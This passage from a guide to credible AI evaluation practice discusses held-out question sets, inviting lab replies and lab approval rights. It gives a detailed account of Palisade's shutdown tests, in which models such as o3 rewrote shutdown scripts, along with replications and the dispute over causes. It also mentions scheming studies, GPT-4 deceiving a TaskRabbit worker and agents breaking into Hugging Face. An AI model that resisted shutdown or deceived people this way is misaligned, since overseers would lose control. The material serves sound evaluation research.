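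A hash shows that the questions haven't changed, but not that they are good. The team can give the full set to someone readers trust to check that, as with hazardous transcripts. ISED suggests that impartial third parties, including the government institutes in its international network, could keep held-out sets and run the tests. An institute may not have time for every two-person project, so an academic with no stake in the result may be a more realistic choice. That person could publish a short statement of what they checked. If they also run the test on a closed model, the lab that runs the model will still see the questions.

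The team can also set a date for releasing everything. It might publish the score, the hash and 20 sample questions now, then the remaining questions and the transcripts in a year, when it has written new questions. Readers could then check the files against the hash and look for mistakes in the questions and the scoring. A year is a long wait, and the lab may have withdrawn the model by then, so a shorter delay is better if the team has no further tests planned.

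## What happens when a lab or a peer is invited to reply?

Even a team whose questions never leaked can misinterpret its result. People who didn't run the test may think of an explanation the team missed. The team can ask the lab or other researchers for a reply before or after it publishes.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest way to invite a reply is to send the lab a draft, so that it can point out mistakes of fact and setup. With the flight-booking test, the lab might answer that the team had left the model's reasoning switched off, or had described the tools in a format the model handles badly. METR did this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents used inside four labs. It sent the labs a draft a week before the planned publication date, then made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But the lab can't catch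 a mistake that the draft doesn't show, such as a grader that marks good bookings as failures, so the team should send the transcripts too.

The team can also publish the lab's or peer's reply beside the result. Comments on a draft usually stay private, so a team can fix the easy points and ignore the awkward ones. A published reply lets readers see the objections the team didn't accept. This is most useful when both sides agree on the numbers but disagree about how to interpret them.

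If the team and a critic are both willing, they can design an experiment together to settle their disagreement, an approach researchers often call adversarial collaboration. Before running it, they preregister the prompts, the scoring, and the result each side expects. This can expose a test that would give the same result under either explanation, but it takes more time than the other forms of reply, and the critic has to share the work.

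Finally, the team can release its code and challenge anyone to reproduce the result or make it disappear. An open challenge is a good way to find results that depend on one phrase in a prompt. But everyone who runs the released code repeats its mistakes. If the grader in the flight test looks for the reservation under the wrong date, a hundred reruns will all be wrong in the same way. Someone who rebuilds the test from a description is more likely to notice the error.

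### Palisade's shutdown test

Palisade's work on whether AI agents resist shutdown shows how much replies can change what readers take from a result. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, described the first experiments on 26 May 2025. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. After the third problem, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next. The model could ask for it anyway and leave the job unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script.

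Palisade published a fuller account in July. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without it.

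Some readers had objected to the first results because the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. Schlatter and colleagues tested this objection with four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave allowing shutdown priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. Codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when it was told to allow it even if the work was unfinished.

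Other readers suspected the instruction was in the wrong place, because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's. When Schlatter and colleagues moved it to the developer's part of the prompt, the models resisted more often.

The researchers also looked for signs of a survival drive. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the model would never run again increased resistance in all of them, though the researchers thought the models probably recognised that scenario as fiction. They said they didn't know for certain why the models behaved this way, and they released their code and unfiltered transcripts.

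### Google DeepMind rebuilds the test

By then, a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models was already investigating another explanation. It had started before Palisade released the code, so it rebuilt the environment from the published transcripts. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each row:

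| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown notice might appear and it must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

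Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that looked at a file first, or tried to hand in its answers early, failed even if it then allowed the shutdown, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure. This difference in scoring probably explains most of the gap between Palisade's runs, in which Gemini always complied when told to allow shutdown, and the 84% in Google DeepMind's.

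The stricter measure also caught some attempts, such as renaming the shutdown script, that Palisade's would have missed if they failed. But it was too strict in some runs where Gemini stopped issuing commands because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown. The measure counted those runs as failures. The researchers noticed this, and their improved prompt also told the model to keep asking for problems. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects changes to both the model's priorities and its understanding of how to comply.

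Google DeepMind tested its improved prompts on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to check that the new wording didn't work only on Gemini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Google DeepMind could also read Gemini's reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't show users o3's reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply, it typically reasoned that it had to finish the maths or save its progress. In 33% of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of the smaller number with a warning, its reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A lab's reply can sometimes give a small team evidence like this, which the team couldn't collect itself.

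The researchers concluded that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive. They didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but thought the environment was too sensitive to wording to measure one. They still saw a danger of accidents, because an agent in ordinary use will often receive instructions that don't cover every situation.

Google's researchers were still writing when Palisade's follow-up appeared. It seemed to contradict them because resistance had persisted despite clearer instructions. They ran Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that these worked less well than their own, so much of the disagreement came from the prompts. Google has a commercial interest in a harmless explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but testing Palisade's prompts gave readers a better reason to believe its researchers than a general objection would have.

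Palisade almost certainly didn't ask for this reply. Google DeepMind credits Rohin Shah with suggesting the study and doesn't mention an invitation or any contact with Palisade beforehand. Palisade made the reply possible by publishing its transcripts, but if the two teams had exchanged drafts, they could have found the differences in wording and scoring before either published.

### Running the released code

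Once Palisade had released the code, anyone with a paid account could test its claims. A commenter on the July post suspected that the models acted as if they were still in training, with a hidden grader about to score their answers, so the commenter rewrote the prompt to offer the model points for allowing a shutdown. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. The result for o3 is the most convincing, because the commenter had refined the prompt on the other two models.

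The commenter then added a line much like Palisade's warning that the model would never run again. Palisade had found that its warning substantially increased resistance to shutdown, but with the new prompt the added line made almost no difference, and no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The commenter had also clarified some confusing details, such as the use of "task" for both a single problem and the whole job, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the points.

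Another commenter reported no resistance in 15 runs of a home-made version. A member of Palisade's team replied that the setup was unclear, and explained how to run Palisade's own code with a different prompt. This suggestion was sensible, because a true rate of up to about 18% is compatible with seeing no cases in 15 runs, and a different environment might also have changed the behaviour.

A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which offers courses in AI safety, used Palisade's code. When told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported resistance in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs for the same model and condition. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time (z ≈ 1.9), so the difference is borderline. The result is neither an exact match nor a failed replication.

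The participant then adapted Google DeepMind's wording to Palisade's environment, and o4-mini did not resist in any of 100 runs. If the true rate of resistance were still 15%, the chance of that result would be less than one in ten million, so the new wording clearly had an effect. But the participant overstated this by writing that it "fully eliminates" resistance and giving a standard error of zero. The usual formula always gives zero when no cases are observed, and the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

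Google DeepMind replicated the result in an environment it wrote itself, so a bug in Palisade's code is unlikely to explain why both teams saw resistance. The BlueDot participant's replication used Palisade's code and scoring, so its rates are easier to compare with Palisade's, but a flaw in the scoring would have affected both.

### The behaviour and its cause

Together, these tests leave little doubt that some models sometimes interfere with a shutdown in this environment, and that how often they do so depends largely on the wording of the instructions. The tests don't establish why the models interfere.

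One reason is that both explanations fit the effect of wording. A model may resist shutdown because it has misunderstood what the user wants most. Or it may resist because staying on helps it finish the job, and give way only when an instruction is explicit enough. A critic commenting under the Google DeepMind post argued for the second explanation, citing instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead a system to the same intermediate steps, such as staying on. On this view, a clear prompt suppresses one instance of the behaviour but doesn't change the reasoning that led to it.

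One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that avoiding shutdown because of the current task is importantly different from trying to survive regardless of instructions. The researcher no longer saw Palisade's test as evidence that models do the latter. The critic thought the distinction mattered much less, because a model that decided anew in every conversation to avoid shutdown would be almost as dangerous. The researcher answered that if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, and the model obeys them, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid.

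Their exchange also shows why it is hard to design a deciding experiment. The critic asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would stop the resistance, and expected that it wouldn't. The researcher agreed, but because the model can't tell what the user intends in such a strange situation. Since both sides predicted the same result, the test would not have settled their disagreement. A reader of Palisade's post suggested a more promising test, in which shutdown would be the model's main task and the maths an exception to it. If resistance depended on which task was the main one, that would suggest the model was prioritising its main task rather than acting on a survival drive.

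Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade treated a survival drive as one of several possible explanations for why models resist shutdown, and a member of the team wrote in the comments that it mostly wasn't a good one. Another Palisade employee objected that unclear instructions can't fully explain the resistance either, because some models resist even after repeated statements that shutdown comes first, and resist more when the instruction comes from the developer.

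Later work added evidence but didn't settle the question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Palisade's later paper tested 13 models, and that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The critique accepts that these results give some support to the claim that leading systems can resist shutdown. But it notes that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and argues that much of the data might count as evidence against widespread resistance. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a version of the test with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it.

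In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research wrote that current research on behaviour mostly shows that a model can do something under certain conditions, and reveals less than one would like about when and why. It planned to vary prompts and environments systematically, and to examine the internals of open-weight models. This fits its critics' main finding, that the original test couldn't identify a cause.

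### A critique of the wider literature

In the same month as Palisade's fuller account, researchers at UK AISI criticised a field of similar work, the study of "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers or users don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and attributed too much human thought to the animals.

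One example Summerfield and colleagues give is a famous story about GPT-4, which supposedly set out to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and tricked him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. They point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model couldn't browse the web, did the browsing for it. These details make the story much weaker evidence that the model came up with the plan, though the deception may be just as interesting.

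They also complain that many studies have no control condition, describe models in terms of beliefs and desires without enough justification, and use elaborate stories that push the model towards bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's last test is a good example of the control condition they want. It removed the conflict between the maths and the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique in a public reply and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that controls are essential for claims about how likely a behaviour is, but saw less need for them when the aim is to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules, since one genuine failure is enough. The researcher rejected the complaint about describing models in terms of beliefs and desires, arguing that this language is often the clearest and most accurate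 way to describe what a model does.

The reply also disputed a point of fact. Summerfield and colleagues had written that the researchers behind a study of blackmail by AI models "admit" in supplementary material that their scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. According to the reply, the researchers had said prominently throughout their work that the scenario was a stress test and not normal use. Two teams can easily settle a disagreement like this by discussing a draft. More drafts probably wouldn't have settled the argument about beliefs and desires, and readers are better off seeing both sides of it.

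### A right to comment and a right to approve

A team that invites comments still decides what to publish, but a lab with the right to approve the report can demand changes or block publication. Readers often can't tell which arrangement applied, because the finished report may look the same.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The story's two unnamed sources said both labs were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it removes confidential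 information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

In practice, a lab's power to remove confidential information from a report can overlap with the power to approve the report. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. If the evidence for a worrying conclusion is confidential, a lab with that power may be able to block the conclusion too.

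The terms of recent evaluations vary widely, even for the same evaluator:

| Arrangement | The lab's power over publication | What evaluators can disclose about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four labs, early 2026 | No approval of the public report, but each lab decided which of its private information METR could include, and could leave the project without public notice | Cuts that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
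| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval by OpenAI | METR disclosed the approval requirement and its limits |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot inside OpenAI, July to August 2026 | OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and could cut sensitive information from a broad public summary | The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the cuts |
| Anthropic's first tier of evaluators | Approval needed to publish | Not stated |
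| Anthropic's second and third tiers | No approval, but Anthropic can require cuts | Evaluators can challenge the cuts publicly |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had agreed to publish only the summary from the OpenAI pilot. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Not knowing about the cuts is probably a bigger problem for readers than the cuts themselves, because readers can allow for two missing paragraphs only if they are told about them.

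Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with SecureBio in the first and METR in the third. The evaluators with the least access need Anthropic's permission to publish, although they presumably see fewer secrets. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review.

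An informal promise can make a contract look less restrictive than it is. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review was only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

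A lab's comments can influence a report even when the lab can't veto it. METR left some unflattering claims out of its report on the four labs because they were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

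A small team that tests a public model through a paid account usually has no private information to protect and no partnership to lose, so it can invite comments without giving anyone a right to approve the result. An early-access agreement may take away that freedom, so the team should read the terms carefully before accepting.

The invitation can be short. The flight-booking team might tell the lab that it will publish on 1 June, ask for corrections by 25 May, and offer to print a reply in full. The team should also say that it will make the final decision. In the published report, it can list each change it made in response and any request it refused. If the lab doesn't answer, the team should say when it sent the draft and that it received no reply, but it shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

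An evaluator can also describe its cuts after publication. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, publicly listed what METR had removed. The list included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Sato added that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

### Advance notice of dangerous findings

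An ordinary draft can leave out dangerous details, but a team that warns a lab about a hazardous finding before publishing it, much as Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple, has to tell the lab enough to reproduce the flaw.

Finding the right person to warn can be difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by labs, security organisations and public databases. They found that labs often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many researchers didn't know the official channels existed. Google's reward programme for security flaws covers only three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

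Of the 12 systems, nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and only three allow anonymous reports. A team that intends to publish should check the disclosure rules before it submits anything.

Some attacks work on models from several labs, so warning only one lab leaves the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, that produces a standard report and can send it to several labs and coordinating bodies at once. A team can also download the report and contact the labs itself. Either way, the team should give the exact model version and say whether it used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Labs need those details to find the fault, and most reporting forms don't ask for them.

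The team should finish its runs before it sends the warning. The lab may change the model or its filters the same day, and the team's saved transcripts would then be the main evidence that the flaw existed. If the team publishes a hash of the transcripts on the day it contacts the lab, it can show later that they predate the fix.

The team should also set a publication date when it notifies the lab. Otherwise, the lab could block an embarrassing result indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix. If the lab has a good reason to need longer, the team can publish the general finding on that date and withhold the working attack until the fix is ready.

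Most results don't need to be delayed for safety. Palisade's shutdown test, for example, showed an unwanted behaviour in a made-up setting and gave attackers nothing they could use. Allowing a week for comments might still have been worthwhile, because Google DeepMind's main objection was about the wording of a prompt.

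## Which practices do reviewers weigh?

Writing a plan, cleaning transcripts for release, testing with larger budgets, keeping a private question set and waiting for a lab's comments all take time. A team of two may manage only two or three of these, so it would help to know which ones change a reader's mind. Surveys record what researchers say they value, and reporting standards set out what a report should contain, but neither shows how a reviewer reacts to a paper by someone they have never heard of. Experiments come closer, but the main ones on preregistration, openness and author prominence tested how people judge other kinds of research, not AI evaluations.

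### What researchers say they value

In *Credibility of preprints*, Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020) asked 3,759 researchers from many disciplines which cues matter when they judge a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. A small team's result usually reaches its first readers in a similar way, without peer review. Respondents gave high ratings to open materials, such as links to data and code, and to signs that someone independent had verified the claims. They rated information about the author and the views of other readers lower.

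If people's behavior matches their answers, a small team can make up for a lack of reputation by releasing its files. The answers also suggest that some responses to a team's work are worth more than others. Google DeepMind's rebuilt version of the shutdown test was an independent check, while a comment under a blog post is only one reader's view.

But the survey recorded how people rated cues, not how they judged papers. Few researchers would want to admit that a famous name impresses them, and some may not notice that it does. Respondents also rated each cue separately, so someone who considered both open data and preregistration very important didn't have to say which mattered more to them.

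Evals-Consensus, a project that began recruiting in early 2026, put similar questions to people who work with AI evaluations. It used the Delphi method, in which participants typically rate a list of statements, see how the rest of the group answered, and then rate the statements again. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a researchers' newsletter, the project worked much like a preregistered study and sought participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The newsletter invited readers to volunteer, so people who already cared about good practice were probably more likely to take part.

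By June the project had published its first guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) adds that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. ALTER (2026), an Israeli policy organisation that lent a staff member to the project, wrote in its mid-year update that the Delphi rounds were complete and work on the results paper had begun. It hopes the results will make it easier to see where experts agree and disagree, but doesn't expect them to be a final answer to what evaluations should look like.

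A Delphi study is good at finding practices that hardly anyone opposes. It is less useful to a team that has time for only two of them, because participants can endorse every item on the list without having to choose among them.

Interviews can reveal concerns that a list of practices leaves out. For the Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations. Ten of them raised or discussed the loss of detail when a whole benchmark is reduced to one score. For example, a team might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, when that figure is actually its accuracy on the advanced problems in a smaller version called MATH-500, as published by one particular company. A small team can avoid this problem with little effort by reporting a score for each type of task and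 naming the exact version of the test.

UK AISI reports that members of the international network of government institutes left open what evaluators should share, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability. They also didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be. A small team that withholds details for safety reasons therefore has no agreed rule to cite.

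### What the standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most specific reporting standard. Its authors wrote it mainly for labs that report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It includes a three-page template that a small team could adapt for other subjects. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get a good mark if the report describes it fully.

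In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide to running and documenting evaluations. The guide is for third-party evaluators, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* describes as organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The Evaluation Cards framework is broader, but an evaluator can leave fields empty and still have a usable record.

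NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with their paper. The 2025 version lets them answer "no" to many questions if they give a reason, and reviewers see the answers.

The table compares these four documents. It uses the summary checklist for STREAM and the framework's list of topics for Evaluation Cards. "Required" means a report must include the item to meet the standard, although all four allow exceptions.

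| Practice | STREAM | International Network | Evaluation Cards | NeurIPS checklist, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing full transcripts and code | Required only in part: one example question and response | Encouraged in part: keep full logs and document the code, with no call to publish either | Encouraged: logs of runs and access to data | Encouraged: code and data |
| Preregistration | Required only to state whether the team preregistered what would prove its conclusion wrong | Encouraged: "best practice" | Encouraged | Absent |
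| Reporting elicitation effort | Required: model version, active safeguards and elicitation techniques | Encouraged in detail, including settings the team discarded | Encouraged: settings and adaptations | Encouraged: settings and computing resources |
| Canary strings and held-out questions | Absent | Private questions encouraged, canary strings absent | Held-out questions and contamination checks encouraged, canary strings absent | Absent |
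| Inviting a reply | Required only to describe notable disagreements about the results | Absent | Absent | Absent, though reviewers comment and authors can answer |

Elicitation is the only practice that all four documents cover in some depth. Writing down the model and its settings also takes almost no effort, so a team that can do only one thing for a reviewer should probably do that.

Following the elicitation advice can make a small team's final score less precise, because it leaves fewer questions for the final test. The International Network recommends using a handful of questions for early experiments, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and a separate 20–30% for the final score. With 40 questions, the final score would use only 8 to 12. If the model got half of 10 questions right, the usual 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 31 percentage points, compared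 with 18 for 30 questions. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more, so a small team can reasonably reverse the proportions.

The guide also suggests a check that suits a small budget better, which is to run a few questions before the main test and compare the results with scores published by the lab or someone else. A large gap may mean that the company serving the model has shortened its context window or is running a compressed version. Finding this out after 1,000 runs would be much more expensive.

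Preregistration gets weaker support than the table suggests. The International Network defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. That definition doesn't mention a public record, so an institute could follow it in private. Private preregistration may be enough for an organisation people trust, but not for a small, unknown team.

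McCaslin and colleagues ask that a report state which results would show that a model has a worrying capability and which would show that it doesn't. This may matter more than the registration itself. For the flight-booking test, a team might write that a success rate above 50% would support its claim and a rate below 20% would count against it. A lab can meet the related requirement on preregistration by admitting that it didn't register anything. Readers then know that the team may have chosen its thresholds after seeing the score.

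Canary strings get the least weight, probably more because of the documents' purpose than because of any judgement that canaries don't work. Reporting standards are meant to help readers interpret the current test, and a canary protects future ones. The International Network's guide also mainly covers tests that somebody else has already written, but a canary is best added when the questions are first written down.

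None of the documents calls for a team to send its draft to the lab. STREAM comes closest by requiring reports to describe notable disagreements, but a team that never asks anyone's opinion will have none to describe. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a kind of outside check for dangerous material. A lab that withholds details can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

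### How much weight the agreement deserves

These standards have overlapping origins, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The systematic review behind Evaluation Cards was originally part of Evals-Consensus, and ALTER's staff member worked on both. The International Network's guide refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, the American draft it builds on, for much of the detail on elicitation. Staff of METR and SecureBio, which run evaluations themselves, helped write STREAM. When a practice appears in all of these documents, several groups may have independently decided to include it, or one group may have persuaded the rest.

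People who write standards also rarely have to choose between recommendations. Reuel and colleagues started with 748 candidate papers and kept 52 that proposed ways to run or report evaluations. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from those 52, about 14 per paper. A two-person team that followed all of them would have little time left for testing.

Published results often lack basic details needed to repeat a test. Reuel and colleagues checked more than 100,000 results for a minimal set of these details, such as the prompt template and the limit on output length. At least one was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a lab and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the details, and the labs' reports contained none. The project relies heavily on a community repository, so it may have missed settings that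 a lab published only in its system card. Even so, a small team that reports these details is likely to look more careful than most of its competitors.

In the same data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reviewers therefore have good reason to doubt any single score, whoever published it.

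Some standards focus on the evaluator instead of the test. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer and colleagues propose that reports cover the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, access to resources, process integrity and how others reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. A small team can provide all of this in a paragraph. Palisade's paragraph would include its aim of slowing potentially dangerous research. Some readers would count that against it, but they would probably do so more if they found out later from somebody else.

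Few of these standards bind small teams. The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and outside it, but that code applies to companies that provide models. For an independent team, the main practical consequence of ignoring a standard is probably a bad review.

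### What reviewers are asked to judge

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that many researchers in the field use, asks reviewers whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR doesn't require a paper to be highly original or to beat an earlier result. Conference and journal reviewers don't work through a list of the five practices.

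This suits a small team that keeps its claim narrow. If a team has one genuine case of an agent cheating at chess but writes that agents "often" cheat, a TMLR reviewer can fairly ask for the total number of games. The easiest way to satisfy that reviewer may be to remove "often".

In its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing resources than the experiments in the paper, for instance on preliminary or failed attempts. A team that tried 40 prompts and reported one should mention the other 39 here. This disclosure bears on p-hacking because reviewers learn that there are discarded results, even though they can't see them. NeurIPS also says that reviewers shouldn't reject a paper simply because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it usually is for a new benchmark.

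### Does openness make people trust a result more?

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested whether preregistration increases trust. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, they asked academics to read a description of a study and rate how much they trusted the result. They varied whether the study was preregistered and whether the academic was familiar with its author.

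The team analysed responses from 209 academics and found no clear evidence for or against an effect of either preregistration or familiarity. This differed from their pilot result. They had to exclude 68% of the completed responses because those participants hadn't noticed the differences between the descriptions, which left too few responses to answer the question.

Preregistration may still affect trust. The exclusions may be the most useful finding for a small team, since they suggest that many readers overlook a preregistration or don't understand what it means. A sentence beside the main result, such as "we fixed this scoring rule on 3 March, before the first run", is harder to miss than a link in a footnote and also explains why the date matters.

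There is better evidence that visible openness helps in general. Schneider, Rosman and colleagues (2022) studied badges that some journals print on papers with open data, open materials or a preregistration. In three experiments, they compared papers that had earned badges, papers that visibly hadn't, and papers with no badge information. Among 250 scientists and 270 students, badges increased trust in the researchers. Among 257 members of the public, trust was also lower when a paper visibly hadn't earned badges, but earned badges had no clear advantage over no badge information.

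The experiments measured trust in the people behind a study, which isn't the same as accepting its conclusion. A badge also requires no effort from the reader. A repository of 1,000 transcripts persuades a reviewer in the same way only if the reviewer is satisfied that it exists. A reviewer who opens it may find mistakes, which is a good reason to release transcripts but means that openness can lower a reader's opinion of a weak result.

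### How much does the author's name matter?

The evidence on author prominence is much stronger. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a selective computer science conference on web search and data mining. Four reviewers judged each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations.

Reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. The odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors, 1.58 times for top universities and 2.10 times for top companies. If a paper has a 20% chance of a positive recommendation when its authors are hidden, multiplying the odds by 1.63 raises that chance to about 29%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to about 34%.

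Authors' names also influenced which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers could bid for the ones they preferred. Those who saw the names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. An unknown team may therefore lose some of its best-qualified readers before anyone looks at its methods.

Tomkins and colleagues compared different papers, so they had to account for the possibility that famous authors write better ones. They could do this because blinded reviewers judged the same papers without seeing the names. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a simpler design in *Nobel and novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review one finance paper, written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some only the junior author's,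 and some neither.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| The Nobel laureate | 23% |
| No name | 48% |
| The little-known researcher | 65% |

The text was the same in every case, so the name accounts for the gap of 42 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. More people also agreed to review the paper when the invitation named the laureate. The experiment used only one paper, and the contrast between its authors was about as large as possible. The difference between an institute and a two-person team is probably smaller. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the survey in which researchers rated author information as relatively unimportant. Researchers may believe they judge the evidence and still read it more generously when they recognise the name.

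There is good evidence that a name can change a reviewer's decision about identical work, but these experiments didn't measure the equivalent effect for most of the five practices. They also don't establish how much more reputation matters than preregistration, if it does, because they measured different outcomes (trust in one case and recommendations in the other) and the preregistration study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

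### What anonymous review can do for unknown authors

NeurIPS and TMLR both hide authors' names from reviewers, which removes much of a small team's disadvantage. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, hiding the junior author's name reduced rejection recommendations from 65% to 48%. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper also can't compare a small team with the lab whose model it tested.

The protection of anonymous review is easy to lose. Teams often post a preprint or blog post first, because waiting several months for a decision would make the result less useful, and a reviewer can find that post with a quick search. A team that submits to an anonymous venue also has to make a clean copy of its repository and check it, including any transcripts, for usernames, folder names and account addresses. For registered plans, the Open Science Framework can create an anonymous link, and AsPredicted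 can produce an anonymous copy.

Anonymity also hides information that reviewers could reasonably want. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues ask for details such as who ran the test and what conflicts of interest they had, which an anonymous submission removes. A team can disclose some of this without giving its name, for example by stating that a philanthropic donor paid for the work, that the team bought access through an ordinary account, and that the lab had no right to approve the paper.

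Peer review can't do much about the suspicion that a team invented its data. Reviewers seldom rerun an expensive test, and they normally assume that the runs took place, so an anonymous review won't usually reveal fake logs. Hiding the authors' names only ensures that reviewers trust an unknown author as much as a famous one.

The benefit of anonymity also ends when the paper comes out. Journalists, policy staff and lab employees see the names and read the result with the usual assumptions. Many small teams never submit their work to a conference or journal, so their readers see the names from the start. For a small team, acceptance at a venue with anonymous review may be most useful as a credential, because it shows that several people who didn't know who wrote the work found it good enough to accept.

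### Learning from public reviews

NeurIPS and TMLR review papers through OpenReview, a website where anyone can read many of the reviews and the authors' replies. A small team can look up papers similar to its own and see what reviewers asked for. If two reviewers of a chess-hacking paper asked how many games the team had left out, a team writing a similar paper can report its own number in the first draft.

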